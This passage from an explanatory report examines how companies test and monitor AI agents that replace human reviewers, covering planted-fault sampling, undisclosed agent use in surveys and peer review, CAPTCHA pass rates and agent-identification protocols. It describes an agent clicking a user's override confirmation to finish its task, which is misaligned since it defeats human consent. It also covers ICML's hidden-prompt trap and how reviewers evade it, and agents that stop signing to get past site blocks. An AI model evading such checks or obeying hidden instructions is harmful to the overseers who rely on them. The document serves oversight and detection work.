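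A single month's sample can't reliably reveal a drop in detection from 80% to 50%. The sample will contain no faulty invoices 44% of the time at 80% detection and 13% of the time at 50%. If the company raised an alarm at three or more faulty invoices, it would do so in about 5% of the months in which detection was still 80%, and would miss the drop two times out of three. Even these figures assume that the person re-checking catches every fault, which is unlikely when she knows that the agent has already passed the invoice.

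Fifty planted faults give a much clearer answer:

| Monthly check | Agent detects 80% | Agent detects 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty invoices in a sample of 200 passes | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Planted faults stopped, out of 50 | 40 | 25 |

An alarm that goes off when fewer than 34 faults are stopped in a month would do so by mistake in about 1.4% of months and would catch the drop to 50% detection about 99% of the time. A person would have to re-check roughly 4,000 passed invoices a month to get similar certainty. Smaller declines take longer to notice. If detection falls to 70%, the alarm goes off in only about a third of months, so the tester should also check the total for the last three months, which averages 120 stopped faults at 80% detection and 105 at 70%.

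The other limit in the table of stages comes from the referral rule. If 5% of faults get past the rule, as in the calibration example, more than six of 50 would get past it by chance in about 1% of months. Some planted faults are referred to the clerk, so they also test her.

The random sample is still worth keeping, even though it gives little information about the detection rate. Finding even one unfamiliar kind of fault in the sample can show that the planted set is incomplete. The tester can also mix a few known faults into the sample to find out whether the person re-checking it is paying attention.

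The number of invoices the agent stops is a useful signal that takes no extra work to collect. The agent normally stops about 209 a month, and if its detection rate fell to 50%, it would stop about 149. A fall in this number doesn't prove that detection has declined, because suppliers may have sent fewer faulty invoices, but it is a reason to check the planted faults.

Somebody should also look at all the verdicts together every few months, grouped by supplier and type of fault, to find patterns like the one at Bhandari's packaging site.

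If an alarm goes off, the company needs people who can take the work back. Bainbridge pointed out, in an argument that Dissanayake and colleagues cite, that automation takes away the practice people need when it fails. A clerk who has seen only referrals for a year may be slow at ordinary invoices, and a company with no clerks left can't take the work back. The company can keep a clerk in practice by leaving her a few hundred ordinary invoices a month, which also keeps the human baseline up to date.

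### Changes that require a new test

Planted faults reveal a decline only after the agent has been making more mistakes for some weeks. Many declines have a known cause, so the company can test before the change takes effect. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes that affect what the agent does from those that affect only how people judge it, and the same distinction works for invoices:

| Change | What to repeat |
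|---|---|
| New model version, or new software around the model | The whole acceptance test and the calibration |
| New wording in the agent's instructions | The same |
| New screen layout or version of one of the three programs | The same, on new copies of the programs |
| New mix of cases, such as suppliers from another country | The same, with cases from the new group added |
| New definition of a fault | Score the stored runs again, if they contain all the evidence the new rule needs |
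| New costs or wages | Recalculate the margin and the threshold from stored results |

Even a small change in wording needs a full test. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, one added instruction raised GPT-5's stopping rate more than tenfold, and another change could just as well lower it. The contract with the model's supplier should fix the version and require notice of any update. Otherwise, the company may learn of a new model only from the agent's results on planted faults.

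#### What the record must hold

The record of each verdict should let an auditor find out two years later why the company paid for 100 chairs, without relying on anyone's memory. It should include the invoice number and time, the verdict and its reason, the stated confidence, and the threshold in force at the time. It should also include the screenshots and commands, and the exact versions of the model, its instructions, the surrounding software and the specification, so that the tester can reconstruct what the agent saw and find every other invoice that the same version reviewed.

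The record must also state whose verdict took effect. If the clerk saw the agent's recommendation before deciding, or someone overrode a stop, the record must include that fact with the person's name and reason. Without these details, nobody can later separate the agent's error rate from the clerk's. The list of planted faults belongs outside the record, where neither the agent nor the clerk can open it.

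### Agents already in use

Most deployed agents seem to work under close supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. In 68% of them, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate the results. Checking one invoice in three programs could easily take more than ten steps. These figures cover agents of all kinds and don't measure how many agents have taken over review work or how many errors those agents miss.

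For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. The developers supervised the agents by setting limits in advance, planning the work with them, watching them live and reviewing the results afterwards. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the interviews, the developers did little watching live and relied more on reviewing afterwards, the kind of checking that went badly in the experiments above.

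The Swedish mammography trial is a much better documented case of AI taking over part of a review. But a radiologist still read every image, so the trial did not reach the invoice company's third stage, in which nobody looks at the easy cases. The packaging site's rating tool was in ordinary use at the advisory stage, but the available information comes from a consultant's account that gives no error rates.

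## When an agent replaces the reviewer and nobody is told

In a planned handover, the company knows whose verdict takes effect. But the clerk could also install an interface agent herself and let it review the invoices under her login without telling anyone. The finance director and the auditors would still believe that a person had checked every invoice. This is silent substitution, in which an agent does a step and the people who rely on that step believe a person did it.

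It can happen in four ways:

- A reviewer delegates the work to an agent under her own login, as the clerk does here.
- A contractor does so. The company pays an outside firm for human review, and someone at the firm uses an agent.
- An organisation automates the step but keeps the old description, so its audit papers still state that accounts staff review every invoice.
- A person stays in the step and approves whatever the agent recommends. She really does click the button, so the record looks right, but she no longer judges anything.

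Any of these may also break a law that requires human review. The documented cases mostly concern individuals, probably because researchers can examine their texts and keystrokes. Outsiders have little to examine when an organisation automates its own review step.

### Crowd workers and survey respondents

Most people in the documented cases copied a question into a text-only chatbot and pasted the answer back. An interface agent can open the questionnaire, click through it and submit it by itself. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuum between the two, since many people delegate only part of the work.

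In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave a summarising task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. Based on keystrokes and a text classifier, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers used a language model. The follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the share at around 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to use one, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half.

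Later work on online surveys gives very different figures. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) looked for people using text models in the summer of 2025. It flagged those who repeatedly copied questions and pasted in outside text, or who admitted using AI. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) and an April 2026 preprint, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for interface agents.

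| Study | What it counted | MTurk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Signs of a text model | 83.7% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five tests for interface agents | 41.0% | 6.0–19.6% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* | An automated check for agents | 11–16% | 1% or less |

Zhang and colleagues chose their five tests by trying twelve on agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. The best one checked for signs of automated typing, such as an unusually even rhythm or too few keystrokes. It flagged every commercial agent that worked without human help and none of the people. Together, the five tests flagged 2.4% of the people. On Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, they flagged 12 of 200 respondents. At the 2.4% rate, they would flag about five even if no agent had taken part. Some of the others may have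 been people who pasted text.

The preprint's low figures also call for some caution. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool used in it, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that outside researchers can't test the tool. The flagged responses on MTurk looked more like the output of old scripted bots than of language models.

Westwood, the political scientist who raised that objection, had started much of the alarm with *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). He built an agent that passed his own checks for attention and for AI, but he didn't measure how many such agents were taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) call the threat overstated, though one of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it. Robinson's *The Bots Have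 Arrived* reports that CloudResearch, a competitor of Prolific, has since detected fully autonomous agents attempting real surveys. Interface agents have therefore probably reached online surveys, but they are still too rare on the better platforms to measure well.

None of these people had to inspect records in several programs, so the rates are weak evidence about invoice clerks. But they show that some people paid by the task will delegate the work when nobody is watching.

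### Peer reviewers

Peer review is closer to the clerk's work because a reviewer inspects a paper and recommends whether to accept it. In the known cases, text models write or polish the review.

Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a classifier on older reviews and applied it to newer ones. It classified about 20% of the 2025 reviews at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and about 12% of those at the journal *Nature Communications* as AI-generated. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) mentions an estimate by Pangram Labs, which makes a text classifier, that about 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews were entirely AI-written. That estimate has not been peer-reviewed.

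ICML, another large machine learning conference, had stronger evidence in individual cases. In 2026, some of its reviewers agreed to review under a policy that banned language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked for violations. They put an instruction in each paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, telling a model to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by accident. The phrases appeared in 795 reviews by 506 people. The conference removed those reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers who wrote them.

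The trap caught only careless users, because anyone who rewrote the model's text or removed the instruction escaped it, and the method was public knowledge for most of the review period. It flagged 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said in an anonymous survey afterwards that they had used a model, based on 732 answers. The true share is uncertain because only about 7% of all reviewers took the survey, and it excluded those already caught.

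Reviewers who use a model don't always hand over their judgement to it. The most common uses were polishing text and understanding the paper. ICML's second, more permissive policy allowed both but prohibited having a model assess the paper. Even so, 14.8% of the reviewers under that policy had a model identify strengths or weaknesses, and 16.2% had it draft an outline or parts of the review. These uses are closer to replacing the reviewer, and the people who relied on the reviews had no way to tell when they had occurred.

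### What is lost even if the agent is accurate

The auditors rely on a measured error rate, but if an agent has secretly replaced the clerk, that rate was measured on someone who no longer does the work. The clerk's detection rate was 85%, while her agent's may be 80% or 95% and may change overnight when the model's developer releases an update. The company won't repeat its tests because it doesn't know that anything has changed.

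Substitution can also spoil the test of an official replacement. If the clerk already uses an agent when the tester measures her, and the company then tests the same agent against this "human" baseline, the two will miss nearly the same faults. The agent would pass the non-inferiority test however many faults it misses.

Responsibility also becomes unclear. If an auditor asks the clerk why she approved an invoice for 100 chairs, she can't explain the decision, because the agent made it. She broke the rules, but perhaps her manager gave her a minute per invoice and never asked how she kept up. One ICML reviewer admitted not feeling complete ownership of the review. Of the reviewers who used a model, 82.6% said they stood behind every substantive claim, though this is easy to say in a survey.

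The damage can spread to the evaluation of AI itself, because developers use human labels to find out whether a model is right. Suppose a model agrees with real people on 80% of cases, but 30% of the "human" labels secretly come from the same model. Its measured agreement is then

0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 80% = 86%,

if it answers the same way each time. The model looks six points better without having improved.

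Surveys can be distorted in the same way. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, while people tested in person gave 0.86. After the researchers removed responses that failed their tests, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### When two reviewers are really one

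Many organisations have a second person check important cases. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of faulty invoices. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of the faulty invoices. If both secretly use the same model and it gives them the same verdicts, they miss the same 10%, so the second review catches no faulty invoices that the first one missed.

For anything in between, with *m* as each reviewer's miss rate and ρ as the correlation between their misses,

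P(both miss) = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

With 200 faulty invoices a month and €480 for each false pass, this gives:

| Correlation | Both miss | Invoices a month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 | €960 |
| 0.56 | 6% | 12 | €5,800 |
| 1 | 10% | 20 | €9,600 |

The middle row uses the average correlation that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found among highly accurate AI judges. Two clerks who work separately wouldn't reach the first row either, because their misses overlap too. But the finance director sees two signatures and has no reason to suspect that the last row may apply.

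The same problem can disable the company's safeguards. If the person who re-checks a sample of the agent's passes secretly asks the same model, she will confirm its mistakes, and a month without findings will seem to show that the agent is working well.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared wrong answers across many models. Two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was over 99% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so replacing a weak second reviewer with a stronger one may make the reviewers' errors less independent.

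*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all failed on six of 46 difficult science questions, often with high confidence, but that sample is too small to show much.

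These percentages can't be used as ρ in the formula because they describe which wrong answer models choose when they are wrong. An invoice reviewer who misses a fault has only one wrong answer, which is to approve the invoice. The company needs to know how often both reviewers miss the same fault. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the models rarely all failed together. The company can measure its own risk by giving both reviewers the same planted faults and counting those that both miss.

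### Signs of substitution

Speed is a poor sign that someone used a model. Xu and Malkin expected people who used one to finish sooner, but the suspected users' median time was about ten minutes, against six for the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it may reflect the platform, since nearly all the suspected users were on MTurk. Both groups made almost the same number of mouse clicks.

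Uniform wording is a more useful sign. Suspected AI answers in that survey were longer and more similar to one another than the rest. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had models imitate real respondents and found that the models' answers varied much less in length from question to question than the respondents' did. In the invoice step, the company could look at the reasons the clerk gives for her stops. If they used to be like "wrong price, see PO" and are now three tidy sentences every time, an agent may have replaced her, or she may only have started using a writing aid.

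Hidden instructions like ICML's work when a model reads the text of a file or web page. An agent that works only from screenshots may never receive them, and one protected against prompt injection should ignore them, so this method tends to catch the worse agents.

Testing with planted faults works however the agent reads the invoices. The tester runs a few popular models on the invoices with planted faults and notes which faults each model misses. Suppose the clerk and one model each miss 8 of 50. If their misses were unrelated, they would share about one (8 × 8 / 50 = 1.3). Sharing seven is suspicious, especially if the clerk used to catch those faults, but it isn't proof, since smudged scans may make both miss the same faults.

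### False accusations

Detection methods that flag many people also flag honest ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, existing text detectors performed close to chance when a model imitated a whole respondent. A new method that compared all of a respondent's answers caught 27.7% of the imitations when the researchers allowed it to flag 5% of real people.

If 200 of 1,000 reviewers secretly used an agent, then at those rates the method would flag 55 of them and 40 of the 800 honest reviewers, so about two in five accusations would be wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 used an agent, it would flag 14 of them and 48 honest reviewers.

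ICML chose the opposite trade-off, accepting that most reviewers who broke its AI ban would go undetected. Its organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every flagged review. This caution seems right when the penalty is a rejected paper, which also hurts co-authors who did nothing wrong. Some researchers still object to the method. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes one who calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the bigger problems of peer review unsolved.

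Mistakes in detecting AI don't affect everyone equally. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that earlier "bots" in online surveys often turned out to be people abroad with weak English. A study that Kim and colleagues cite found that text detectors often label a review as AI-written when a person wrote it and a model only polished it. Reviewers who write in a second language have the most reason to use such polishing. Some of the twelve tests that Zhang and colleagues tried were hard for people, and more than 16% of those tested in person failed them.

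A company that finds a suspicious pattern should therefore start by asking the clerk, for example, to show where she found the conflicting values behind three of her recent verdicts. Someone who did the work can usually do this in a few minutes.

### The case for tolerating undisclosed help

Human review is often poor, and secret help may improve it. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw planted in a paper, while GPT-4 could find some such flaws. In the crowd work study, workers asked not to use a model wrote summaries with fewer of the important keywords. If the clerk's agent catches 90% of the faults where she would catch 85%, the company avoids ten false passes a month, even if it doesn't know why.

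The best evidence on the overall effect comes from ICML, which took the papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random tenth of them to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others. Reviews of the others were about 7% longer, and the senior reviewers overseeing those reviews rated them 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length removed about half of that difference. The researchers found no difference in quality between reviews of the same paper under the two policies.

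Allowing reviewers to use a model did no visible harm but brought little visible benefit. The experiment compared policies rather than actual use, and many reviewers ignored the policy they were given. It also measured how good the reviews seemed, not how many errors they caught.

A stricter rule may also lead reviewers to hide their AI use. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees said they used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy, and more than half said they concealed their use. Some ICML reviewers argued that a ban penalises only honest reviewers, but the ban did change behaviour. Among reviewers whom the conference assigned at random, Pangram's classifier classified 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy.

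If the agent is better than the clerk, the company gains more by using it openly, because it can then test the agent, notice when it gets worse and give the second review to someone who doesn't use the same model. But the clerk has a good reason to keep quiet, since she may lose her job if she tells her employer that an agent can do it. A disclosure rule is therefore likely to work only if clerks can admit to using an agent without risking their jobs.

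The company could add a field to each verdict where reviewers say whether they worked alone, saw an agent's advice, or let an agent decide. It would promise not to punish reviewers for any of these choices, only for answering falsely. A related ICLR rule requires reviewers to disclose their use of a language model and holds them responsible for what it produces.

Such a field won't catch people who lie. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using AI, although copying and pasting suggested that five had. The field worked surprisingly well on browser agents from Anthropic and Perplexity, which reported using AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Google's agent refused to take part. These were small tests in February 2026, and the instructions never told the agents to lie on this particular question.

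Giving each agent a separate account makes the record even clearer, because the log then shows who made each click. But *FP-Agent* (2026) points out that agents on the web identify themselves only voluntarily. If an agent uses the clerk's login, the log records its actions under her name. Several ICML reviewers suggested that the conference provide an approved model that logs its use. For the invoice company, that would mean giving the clerk an agent with its own read-only account, so that it's easier for her to use an agent openly than to hide one.

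## Checks meant to establish that a person is present

A presence check is useless if an agent completes it, whereas a company may still get correct verdicts when a clerk secretly has an agent review invoices. Suppose a web shop gives each new customer a €10 voucher and makes them pick out the pictures that show a bus. The shop uses the answer only as evidence that a person gave it, because a person can open only a few accounts an hour and a program could open thousands.

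An agent that picks the right pictures makes the result of this step false, because the shop now counts a person who was never there. The error rates also have to be read differently, because the agent is the reviewer in the invoice step, but here the CAPTCHA is the reviewer and the agent is a case it should stop. If an agent solves 90% of the puzzles, the CAPTCHA has a false-pass rate of 90% for that agent. A person who fails the puzzle counts as a false alarm.

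### How often agents pass

*HLL* (Humanity's Last Line of Verification; Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents pass such checks. Its ten families of CAPTCHA include typing distorted text, dragging a puzzle piece into place and clicking icons in a given order. Eight models attempted them in a simulator. The researchers varied the difficulty of the puzzles and the amount of clutter on the page. In some tests, the record of the agent's actions also had to support its answer.

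Only five puzzle families have hard variants and only eight have a test of the action record, so the table compares each condition with ordinary results on the same families. All figures are percentages of puzzles solved. The ordinary averages for the five families are calculated from the published results.

| Model | Ten families, clean / cluttered page | Five families, normal / hard | Eight families, answer only / answer and actions |
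|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 / 79.2 | 97.8 / 62.0 | 88.0 / 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 / 65.8 | 73.7 / 24.0 | 71.3 / 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 / 70.4 | 79.2 / 37.0 | 65.8 / 26.3 |
| Grok-4 | 58.2 / 48.8 | 47.0 / 9.0 | 51.0 / 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 / 26.0 | 32.6 / 6.0 | 29.6 / 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2 / 20.8 | 15.8 / 10.0 | 11.9 / 2.5 |
| GLM-5V | 16.2 / 16.2 | 15.6 / 4.0 | 10.3 / 1.3 |
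| Qwen-Max | 9.4 / 8.6 | 1.2 / 0.0 | 0.7 / 2.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0% on clean pages and 62.0% on the hard variants. The hard variants came from families it was very good at, so the added difficulty lowered its score by about 36 points, more than the 28-point gap between the two averages. Its weakest family on clean pages was clicking icons in order, where it scored 55.5% and no other model scored above 33%.

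Clutter lowered success rates less on average, but GPT-5.4's success with sliders rose from 68.5% on clean pages to 100% on cluttered ones, while its success with a board puzzle fell from 61.5% to 26.0%. Clutter probably doesn't make sliders easier, so chance or some difference between the test batches may explain part of this. The paper gives no sample sizes, which makes small differences in the table hard to interpret.

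### Right answers from the wrong process

The ranking changed when the actions had to support the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 45.0% and GPT-5.4 at 26.3%. The difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much, but Gemini's 21-point lead over Claude is less likely to be due to chance. On puzzles that require restoring a scrambled picture, Claude solved 96.5% when only the answer counted and none when its actions also counted.

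Process and outcome scores can favour different models. Suppose two agents each review 1,000 invoices. The first gives the right verdict on 980 but opens all three records for only 600. The second is right on 970 and opens all three records for 950. A company that shortlists agents by verdicts alone would drop the second before looking at any run logs. The tester should calculate both scores for every candidate from the same runs.

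HLL's action test also partly measures whether the agent behaves like a person, which is reasonable for a CAPTCHA. But an invoice agent doesn't have to move the mouse the way the clerk does, so the company should require only the actions that the verdict depends on, such as opening the delivery record.

### Whether the results show that agents can't replace people

Song and colleagues conclude that agents aren't ready to act as reliable human substitutes in protected workflows. Their results support only the narrower claim that these eight models often failed these puzzles under these rules.

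The study didn't test people under the same rules, so Gemini's 45.0% is hard to judge. People might score 95% or 60% when their actions count as well. An older benchmark, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), compared agents with people and found the agents far behind, but its puzzles were different and the models it tested are now well over a year old.

HLL also doesn't reproduce the bot detection of real websites, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, so an agent's success rate on a live site could be higher or lower. The study doesn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra. Other scores have risen quickly, so the 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 probably understate what the best agents can do now.

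A low score for the agent doesn't mean that the check works, because an agent that is unreliable for its user can still be a serious problem for the site. If a site allows three attempts and their outcomes are independent, an agent that passes 23.8% of the time gets through in 56% of cases.

An agent with a perfect benchmark score still couldn't substitute for a person in these checks, because they exist to establish that a person is present. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* reports the two companies' argument that a CAPTCHA shows only that a person was present at one moment. The person can solve the puzzle and then let an agent take over, which benchmark scores don't measure.

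### Agents that identify themselves

Many agents that visit a website are acting for a real customer, and the site's operator may want to let them in. The operator could then ask agents to identify themselves instead of trying to catch them posing as people.

The most developed proposal is Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for websites, and Major works for Google. The protocol works like this:

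1. The agent's operator creates two matching cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and uses it to check the signature.

An impostor can no longer impersonate another agent by copying its name, because the impostor doesn't have the private key. But a valid signature shows only that the sender holds a key belonging to that address, not that the operator is honest or that a user authorised the request. The draft expressly leaves out how to authenticate people and delegate authority.

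Web Bot Auth can identify a particular agent, but it can't establish that a visitor is human, because an unsigned request may come from a person or from an agent that didn't sign. It therefore can't replace a CAPTCHA.

Large companies back the protocol. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's agent service sign their requests, and Visa and Mastercard built their agent payment schemes on the same foundation. Google is more cautious. It signs only some of its agent's requests and advises websites to keep relying mainly on older checks.

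The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is behind schedule on one for authenticating web bots. IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* gives 30 April 2026 as the date for submitting a specification for approval, but the working group didn't adopt the draft until 1 September.

### Showing whom an agent acts for

Suppose a thousand of the web shop's customers use the same shopping agent and one of them is a fraudster. If the shop can identify only the agent, it has to block all of them or none.

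Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID proof-of-human credential, proposed a framework for this problem on 5 November 2026. It is called Trusted Agent Delegation, and a website could require one of four levels of identification depending on the risk:

| Level | What the website can recognise |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the agent |
| Session | Requests that belong to the same session |
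| Account | The same user across several sessions |
| Unique | The same user everywhere, through a government ID or a credential such as World ID |

If a website reported an abusive user, the agent's operator would have to act against that user. Cloudflare, which sells tools for managing agent traffic, and Tools for Humanity, which issues World ID, both have a commercial interest in this approach. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) presents it as collaborative, but Rijo (2026) points out in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the coalition's members are unnamed.

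A website's operator also needs to know what the user has allowed the agent to do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends giving the agent an access token that names both the user and the agent, so the agent doesn't have to pass itself off as the user. If the invoice clerk's agent had such a token, the log would show that the agent approved the invoice on her behalf. An IETF group is working on standards for this kind of delegation, according to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol*.

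Payment companies need even more specific permission. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. Permission to buy a pair of shoes would not allow an agent to buy a television. OpenAI and Stripe have a separate protocol for agent checkout.

Fullstory's *Agent Identification Is a Stopgap. Agent Experience Is the Work* reports that Meta and the software company Sierra released another proposal, the Personal Agent Protocol, on 13 November. The protocol lets an agent identify itself and find out what a site permits. Shopify has enabled it for all its merchants, and Meta's agent Muse looks for it on every site. So many competing proposals may slow adoption, because a small shop can't support all of them.

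### Reasons to doubt that this will work

Agents that identify themselves are easier to block, and several large companies do block them. Maynard's *Des agents silencieux sont déjà présents sur votre site* lists some cases from autumn 2026. Amazon blocked Muse from its shop on 20 September, complaining among other things that Muse hadn't identified itself. JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customer accounts on 13 October, and Citi, Schwab and Bank of America took similar steps that week. United Airlines announced a block in November, while Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*.

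Operators have reacted in different ways. Rijo reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026) that Muse began signing a few of its requests around 12 October. At about the same time, xAI's Grok Bot stopped signing, according to Fingerprint's *How to detect Grok Bot AI agent traffic* (2026). OpenAI's Dots agent signs when it runs in the cloud but not when it runs on the customer's own computer. Maynard quotes OpenAI advising customers to switch to their own computer if a site blocks the cloud version. An agent that identifies itself and is blocked can therefore return without identifying itself.

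Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* (2026) gives Arkose's estimate that personal agents identify themselves less than 3% of the time. Arkose, Fingerprint and Maynard's employer Akamai all sell products for dealing with such agents, so they benefit if the problem looks large. But low rates are plausible because identification is voluntary.

Other objections would remain even if every agent signed. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that an agent's identity isn't enough for a site to decide whether to let it in. An honest operator's agent can still misunderstand its user or follow instructions hidden in a web page. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, so the signature doesn't prove that an AI model is involved. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that anyone with access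 to an agent's software or keys can make any number of identical copies.

Stronger identification also reduces privacy. If an agent shows the same key everywhere, websites can combine their records and follow its user between them. The operator of a central registry could see every booking the agent makes. These points come from Indicio, which sells a competing kind of credential, but Meunier and Major also warn against tying a key to an individual. The level of Trusted Agent Delegation that is best for stopping a persistent fraudster also makes honest customers easiest to track.

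### Confirmations that an agent must not be able to give

A website can often let an agent browse and fill in forms, and require the person only before an important action. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the user, a receipt and a way to undo the transaction. A spending cap works even if the site doesn't know its visitor is an agent.

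A confirmation prompt is another presence check. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* points out that if the agent can click "Yes, I'm sure", the record doesn't show that the user consented. The article suggests that risky actions should require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on the user's passkey device or a biometric check. The record should also state what the person saw, and the approval should cover only that.

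The invoice company may have such a step without having noticed it. Suppose its accounting program requires the finance director to confirm every override of a stopped payment. An agent running on her computer under her login might click the confirmation just to finish its task. The tester should try this on a copy of the programs and treat any confirmation the agent can complete as a failure of the accounting program, even if overriding the stop was correct.

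Requiring a person to approve everything would cause a different failure. Ryan Galluzzo of the US standards agency NIST warns of consent exhaustion, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. If the finance director gets forty requests a day, she may start approving them with her passkey without reading them. The check would still confirm that she was present, but not that she had considered the payment.
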